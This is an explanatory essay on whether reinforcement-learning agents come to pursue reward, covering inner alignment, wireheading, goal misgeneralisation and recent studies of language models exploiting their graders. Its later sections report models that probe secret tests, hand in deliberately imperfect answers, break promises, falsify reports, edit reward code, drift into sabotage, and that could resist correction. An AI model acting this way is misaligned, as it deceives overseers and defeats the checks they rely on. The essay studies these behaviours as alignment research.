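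Mikulik's main example is an agent that earns a reward for reaching the exit door of a maze. In training, the exit door is always red. The designers then freeze the policy and put the agent in new mazes, where the exit doors are blue and some other objects are red. The agent might still find the exit, it might break down and walk into walls, or it might travel skilfully to a red object in maze after maze. In the last case, the agent has kept its abilities but pursues something its designers never intended, even though it earned its reward in training exactly as an agent that learned to look for doors would have.

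The goals "go to doors" and "go to red things" fit the training rewards equally well, so the rewards can't determine which one the agent learns. Mikulik expects the learned goal to differ from the reward by default, partly for this reason and partly because an agent with limited resources may find a substitute easier to learn. He and his co-authors use "outer alignment" for choosing a good reward and "inner alignment" for getting the trained agent's goal to match that reward.

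Mikulik also argues that reward can't be the policy's objective, because the policy chooses each action without access to the reward, which only alters the policy between actions. This conclusion is too strong, because an agent can pursue anything it can represent, just as people can work for fame after their death that they will never observe. The lack of access shows that reward doesn't automatically become the goal, but it doesn't settle whether an agent that has a concept of reward will pursue it.

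### Reward as a cause of change

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, developed the idea in a 2022 essay called *Reward is not the optimization target*. He defined a reward optimiser as an agent that mainly values the reward signal, and values it for its own sake, so an agent can earn a lot of reward without being one. Turner argued that deep reinforcement learning would not in general produce reward optimisers, because reward strengthens the computations that led to it.

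Suppose the robot recognises a parcel, drives to the depot and puts the parcel down. The foreman later judges the recording of the shift and presses his button. Training then strengthens the steps that led to this result. If none of those steps involved the button, the robot becomes more inclined to look for parcels and drive to the depot, but the update gives it no reason to care about the button.

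The same reasoning applies to the flap at the depot door. Suppose an untrained robot would hold it down in one shift out of a million. There is then a 99 per cent chance that it never does so in 10,000 training shifts. Holding the flap would get more reward than delivering parcels, but policy gradient methods reinforce only what the agent has done.

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. The limitation matters because some designs, such as AIXI, are built to pursue reward and don't have to learn it as a goal.

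Part of the disagreement about Turner's claim comes from the word "reward". Suppose a program rewards a language model for every letter "e" in its answers, and the trained model deliberately plans answers with as many e's as possible. The model ranks answers exactly as the program does, so in that sense it maximises reward. But if someone rewrites the program to count a's and doesn't train the model further, the model will keep producing e's. It therefore doesn't pursue reward by Turner's definition, which requires it to aim for a high output from the program.

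### Agents that know about their training

One reply accepts Turner's account of what reward does and applies it to an agent that already thinks about reward. A language model has read about graders, unit tests and reinforcement learning before it receives any reward. Suppose it reasons during a coding task that the grader probably runs the tests, so it should focus on passing them, and the attempt earns full marks. Training then makes this reasoning more probable along with the code. The robot was unlikely to find the flap because it could only do so by chance, whereas a language model may be able to work out what would be rewarded.

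This way of thinking also works on many tasks. If 100 kinds of task are each graded on a different quirk, a habit that suits one quirk earns extra reward on one kind of task, while "find out what the grader rewards and do it" can earn extra reward on all 100. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from January 2026, similarly argues that training may favour a single goal that applies in every context, because more circumstances reinforce it.

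The essay also points out that reward is only one of several goals with this advantage. An agent might care about the reward for a whole episode, the return credited to each action, or being selected for deployment whether or not that brings reward. When a language model receives a single undiscounted reward at the end of a task, the return for every action equals the reward for the episode, so the first two agents behave identically. A **schemer**, which seeks reward only to gain influence for some later purpose, can score as well as the others in training, and so can an agent with a patchwork of narrower motives. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that any of the single-minded agents will arise.

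### Agents that keep learning

A different reply concerns agents that go on learning while they work. Such an agent must repeatedly decide whether to use what it already knows or try something new. Suppose the robot has 20 trips left. The depot's left door lets through 0.6 parcels per trip on average. A new door is equally likely to let through 0.3 or 0.8, and one trip is enough to find out which. Always using the left door brings 12 parcels. Trying the new door once and then using the better one brings

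$$0.5 \times (20 \times 0.8) + 0.5 \times (0.3 + 19 \times 0.6) = 13.85$$

The robot should try the new door, but it can work this out only if it can put a trip's direct result and the value of the information it would gain on one scale. The target "go to the left door" doesn't supply such a scale. Defenders of this reply therefore say that reward is the measure of success the agent uses to compare and revise its targets, even if reward isn't a target state. They add that animals, too, seem to weigh very different options on a common scale of value.

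The argument shows that an agent needs some common measure to make this trade-off well, but that measure needn't be the reward signal. The robot in the example compares numbers of parcels, and could treat reward signals as evidence about those numbers. An agent can also explore without comparing anything, as REINFORCE does when it picks actions at random. Once training stops and the policy is frozen, the agent may no longer need the measure that shaped it.

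### A utility function under constant revision

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), Steve Byrnes describes an agent that learns a world model and a model that predicts reward. The agent can't evaluate the true reward function on imaginary situations, so it judges its plans by predicted reward. At any moment, the learned predictor acts as its utility function. A separate routine compares each prediction with the reward that arrives and edits the predictor to reduce the difference. The planner and this routine together form a system that maximises reward, which fits the traditional picture, but the planner alone pursues whatever the predictor currently scores highly, which fits Turner's.

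A small version of the robot illustrates what the planner might come to want. Let the predictor add a weight $w_p$ for each parcel that reaches the depot and $w_s$ for each time the flap goes down. Whenever a reward arrives, each weight whose event has just happened changes by

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(\text{reward} - \text{prediction})$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Every time the flap goes down, the reward is 1. The robot then chooses between delivering two parcels, which also pushes the flap down twice, and holding the flap for ten signals.

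| What the robot has experienced | $w_p$ | $w_s$ | Score for two deliveries | Score for holding the flap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It learned about parcels before it had any concept of the flap | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| It noticed both from the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| It learned about parcels first, then leaned on the flap three times by accident ($\alpha$ = 0.1) | 1 | 0.27 | 2.54 | 2.71 |

In the first case, parcels already predict the reward perfectly when the robot learns about the flap, so there is no error left to correct and the flap gains no weight. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers", and psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". He thinks timing may also keep the agent from pursuing the reward signal, since credit tends to go to whatever came just before a surprise, and the signal comes slightly too late. A bias towards simple sensory patterns would instead favour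 giving credit to the signal, because it is simpler than the concept of a parcel.

Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive towards reward, in which the agent wants more reward if other things are equal, from a strong drive, in which it wants only reward. He expects the weak drive to be more likely, as in humans, because credit spreads over many things. But a weak drive can be enough to make the robot hold down the flap. The robot in the second row values parcels as much as signals, but it can get many more signals by holding down the flap. After enough presses and deliveries, the editing routine would bring $w_s$ to 1 and $w_p$ to 0, since only those weights predict the reward correctly in both cases.

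Byrnes also expects that once the planner understands the routine that edits it, it will by default try to sabotage that routine, for the same reason that an agent guided by its present utility function resists correction. The planner might instead come to value the routine, but he thinks that would require very precise rewards, or tools for reading and changing the agent's internal concepts.

### Reward as evidence of value

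In both Byrnes's design and Turner's account, the reward signal is a force that changes the agent's goals. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx proposes in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026) that it is instead a source of information. He asks what in a human or animal mind corresponds to the reward of reinforcement learning, and finds that it has to meet two requirements to fit the theory. It should be simple enough to come from innate signals, and it should also be what the creature is ultimately trying to get.

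Existing answers meet one demand but fail the other. If reward is the innate signal triggered by food, sex or pain, then people pursue science and love only to get such signals, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces them. If reward is instead the achievement of people's considered goals, such as proving a theorem, then reward can't explain how they acquired those goals.

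De Font-Reaulx argues that the mind tries to obtain a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and that reward signals are evidence about it. In the same way, the brain uses a signal from the retina to estimate how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the distance, not the signal. On this view, a reward produced by trickery is like an optical illusion, which people can discount once they know its cause.

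In the formal version, an unknown parameter $\theta^*$ fixes the basic value $u_{\theta^*}$ of each step. The agent receives an observation $o_{t+1}$ after each step and updates its beliefs about $\theta^*$ by Bayes' rule. It doesn't have to calculate like this, because ordinary temporal-difference learning also arrives at the right values, in the simple case of a table with one entry per state, if the signal is correct on average:

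$$\mathbb{E}\left[o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}\right] = u_{\theta^*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Suppose a robot's delivery has a basic value of 1, but a faulty sensor produces a reward signal of 0 or 2 with equal probability. The average is 1, so the robot still learns the right value. If the signal is systematically misleading, as when sugar tastes good to a creature whose basic value is healthy eating, learning converges on the wrong values.

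Holding down the flap produces a misleading signal of this kind, because the robot receives a 1 for an event with a basic value of 0. A robot that uses temporal-difference learning would come to value holding down the flap, since its update rule treats every signal alike. Only a robot that reasons about where the signal came from can discount it. De Font-Reaulx's claim that a rational agent of this type wouldn't wirehead therefore depends on the agent having a good model of its own signals and beliefs about what they are evidence of. His proposal is a coherent alternative to treating reward as the goal, but it doesn't show that training on reward will produce an agent that reasons this way.

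### Goals learned in games

In an early experiment on learned goals, published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform video game in which the agent earned its reward by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the end of the level. They called this **goal misgeneralisation**, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They also observed agents whose policy did not match their learned value function, so even an agent's value estimates are not a reliable guide to what it pursues.

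Turner and other researchers later studied a network that guided a simulated mouse through mazes to cheese. In training, the cheese was always within a 5-by-5 area in the top right corner. Countless reward functions are consistent with this training, including one that rewards only reaching the bottom left corner in any new maze, so we can predict very little by assuming that the network learned one of them at random. Before seeing how the mouse behaved in new mazes, Turner predicted that it would tend to go to the top right and would seek cheese more strongly once it got there.

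The results were broadly as he had predicted. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close to the top right-hand corner, and when it was only a few steps from where the routes to the two destinations split. The researchers thought this hinted that the network contained several motives whose influence varied with the situation, though they accepted that a simple utility function might still predict its choices.

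These experiments confirm that training on a reward can produce an agent that pursues something that merely accompanied the reward. They can't test the reply about agents that know about their training, because neither network had any evident concept of a grader or a reward.

### Three explanations of cheating

Current language models do have such concepts, and some of them exploit the systems that grade them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) review several cases in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adapted its answers accordingly. A Claude Mythos model gained access to the correct answers and then handed in a deliberately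 imperfect solution, because a perfect score might look suspicious.

At least three motives could produce such behaviour. The model may seek reward, meaning the number that training uses. It may seek a high score on the task, however the grader assigns it and whether or not training uses the score. Or it may have no such goal and follow habits that earlier rewards reinforced, such as labelling difficult tests "skip". These motives lead to different behaviour only when the usual trick doesn't earn a high score or the score doesn't become the reward.

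| Situation | Seeks reward | Seeks a high mark | Follows a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns that the grader now prefers another style of code | Changes its style | Changes its style | Keeps its style |
| The usual trick no longer raises the mark | Drops the trick | Drops the trick | Tends to repeat it |
| Training will ignore the mark for this run | Has no reason to raise the mark | Still tries to raise it | Behaves as usual |
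| The model can raise the reward used in training while its recorded mark stays low | Raises the reward | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone, unless the opportunity resembles one from training |

These predictions are for pure cases, and a real model may mix the three. A reward-seeker might also doubt that training will ignore a run. In its August 2026 investigation of misconduct by OpenAI's agents during an evaluation, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. That fits either of the first two explanations better than it fits a fixed habit.

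### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested the prediction in the first row. Telling a model what the grader prefers proved unreliable. One model treated the stated preference as a trap, and another sided with users because it thought graders would reward that. They therefore trained models further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described what the grader rewarded. The documents never showed an AI system acting on this information, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

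Changing the belief about the grader alone was still ambiguous, since a model may infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. So the researchers gave the grader and a second authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, opposite preferences. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers feature $f$ and the other authority prefers the alternative. A second copy learned the reverse. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates at which the two copies produce $f$, the measure is

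$$\Delta_f = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive number means the model favours the grader's preferences. Most of the features were harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. To check the measure, the researchers first trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. The measure identified the right authority in most cases, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

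They then examined four stages of the training that produced OpenAI's reasoning model o3. These stages came from a run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader rose from the early stages to the late ones, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. This difference makes it less likely that the rise occurred simply because later models were better at absorbing the documents. The rise was clear in some sets of tasks and uncertain in others.

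Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. A supervisor asked the model to promise not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its coding assignment. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | $\Delta_f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

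In one attempt, the late model recalled that leadership regards any broken promise as a failure. It then reasoned that an honest refusal would fail the grader's unit tests, so it made the promise and used the tool anyway. A second test, in which the model had to falsify a report to succeed, gave similar results.

A fixed habit of breaking promises would have produced the same rate under both beliefs. The model could instead have learned a very general habit of recalling what the grader wants and doing it. But that habit uses a representation of the grader's preference to select actions, so the preference is effectively a functional goal.

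The researchers also tested two models that had learned to rewrite unit tests while Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. For a choice between two ways of building lists in code, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents didn't mention rewriting tests, so a narrow habit of rewriting them wouldn't explain the increase.

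This evidence counts against the view that training on reward produces only habits, at least in these models. It doesn't establish that they value reward for its own sake, which is what Turner denied. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about a grader guide its behaviour, whether it wants the grader's approval as an end or as a means. Their definition also covers graders unconnected with training, so it includes models that only want a high mark.

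The evidence for a trend over training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. The method may also miss reward-seeking because models sometimes failed to recall the documents while they worked. However, Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found related evidence with a different method. They write that when its researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

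### The same exploit under another description

Several experiments show that the way instructions describe an exploit affects the outcome of training, even when the model performs the same exploit and receives the same reward. The description shouldn't matter if training simply installed reward as the goal.

The best-known study is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They gave a model information about how to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real coding environments where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that the training had never rewarded, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task **emergent misalignment**.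 When the training instructions presented the same cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour did not appear.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect in models that learn by imitating examples. The researchers took examples of code that works only on the tests provided and added an explicit request for such code to the instructions. Models trained this way were less likely to write such code when nobody asked for it. Requests that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training tended to prevent it better afterwards. Anthropic's summary of the work describes this relationship as noisy and adds that longer training sometimes weakened the protection.

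A plausible explanation is that the request changes what the model learns from the example. A model that cheats against its instructions can learn that it is the kind of system that cheats, whereas one that was asked to cheat can learn to follow instructions, since that already explains its behaviour. The same rewards can fit more than one goal, as in Mikulik's maze, where they fit both "go to doors" and "go to red things". Here, the wording of the instructions helps determine which lesson the model learns from the same rewarded act.

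However, the request doesn't erase the unwanted lesson. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), another paper with the same main title, by Daniel Tan and colleagues, trained models on insecure code while telling them they were malicious. These models behaved well with ordinary instructions, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought out the wider misbehaviour, and even "You write secure code" brought out some of it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment until something in the context triggers it. Good behaviour under one set of instructions is therefore weak evidence about a model's goals in general.

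### Offering a model control of its reward

None of these experiments separates a model that seeks reward from one that seeks a high mark. Researchers would need a case like the one in the last row of the table of predictions, where a model can change the number used in training without improving its mark. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues found that models trained on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks occasionally went on to edit the program that calculated their reward. But such an edit would also help a model that seeks a high mark.

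Redwood Research proposes what it calls honest tests. Developers would truthfully offer a model full control of its own weights and training process inside an isolated system, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about reward in the current episode should accept, even if it knows that the developers may then decide not to deploy it. A schemer should decline, because it would lose its later influence by accepting.

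The test works only if the model believes the offer. The model may suspect that the developers will interrupt it and retrain it, and it would often be right. Developers could try to build a reputation for keeping their word to their models. If they instead train a model to decline such offers, it may keep its goal and learn only to distrust later offers.
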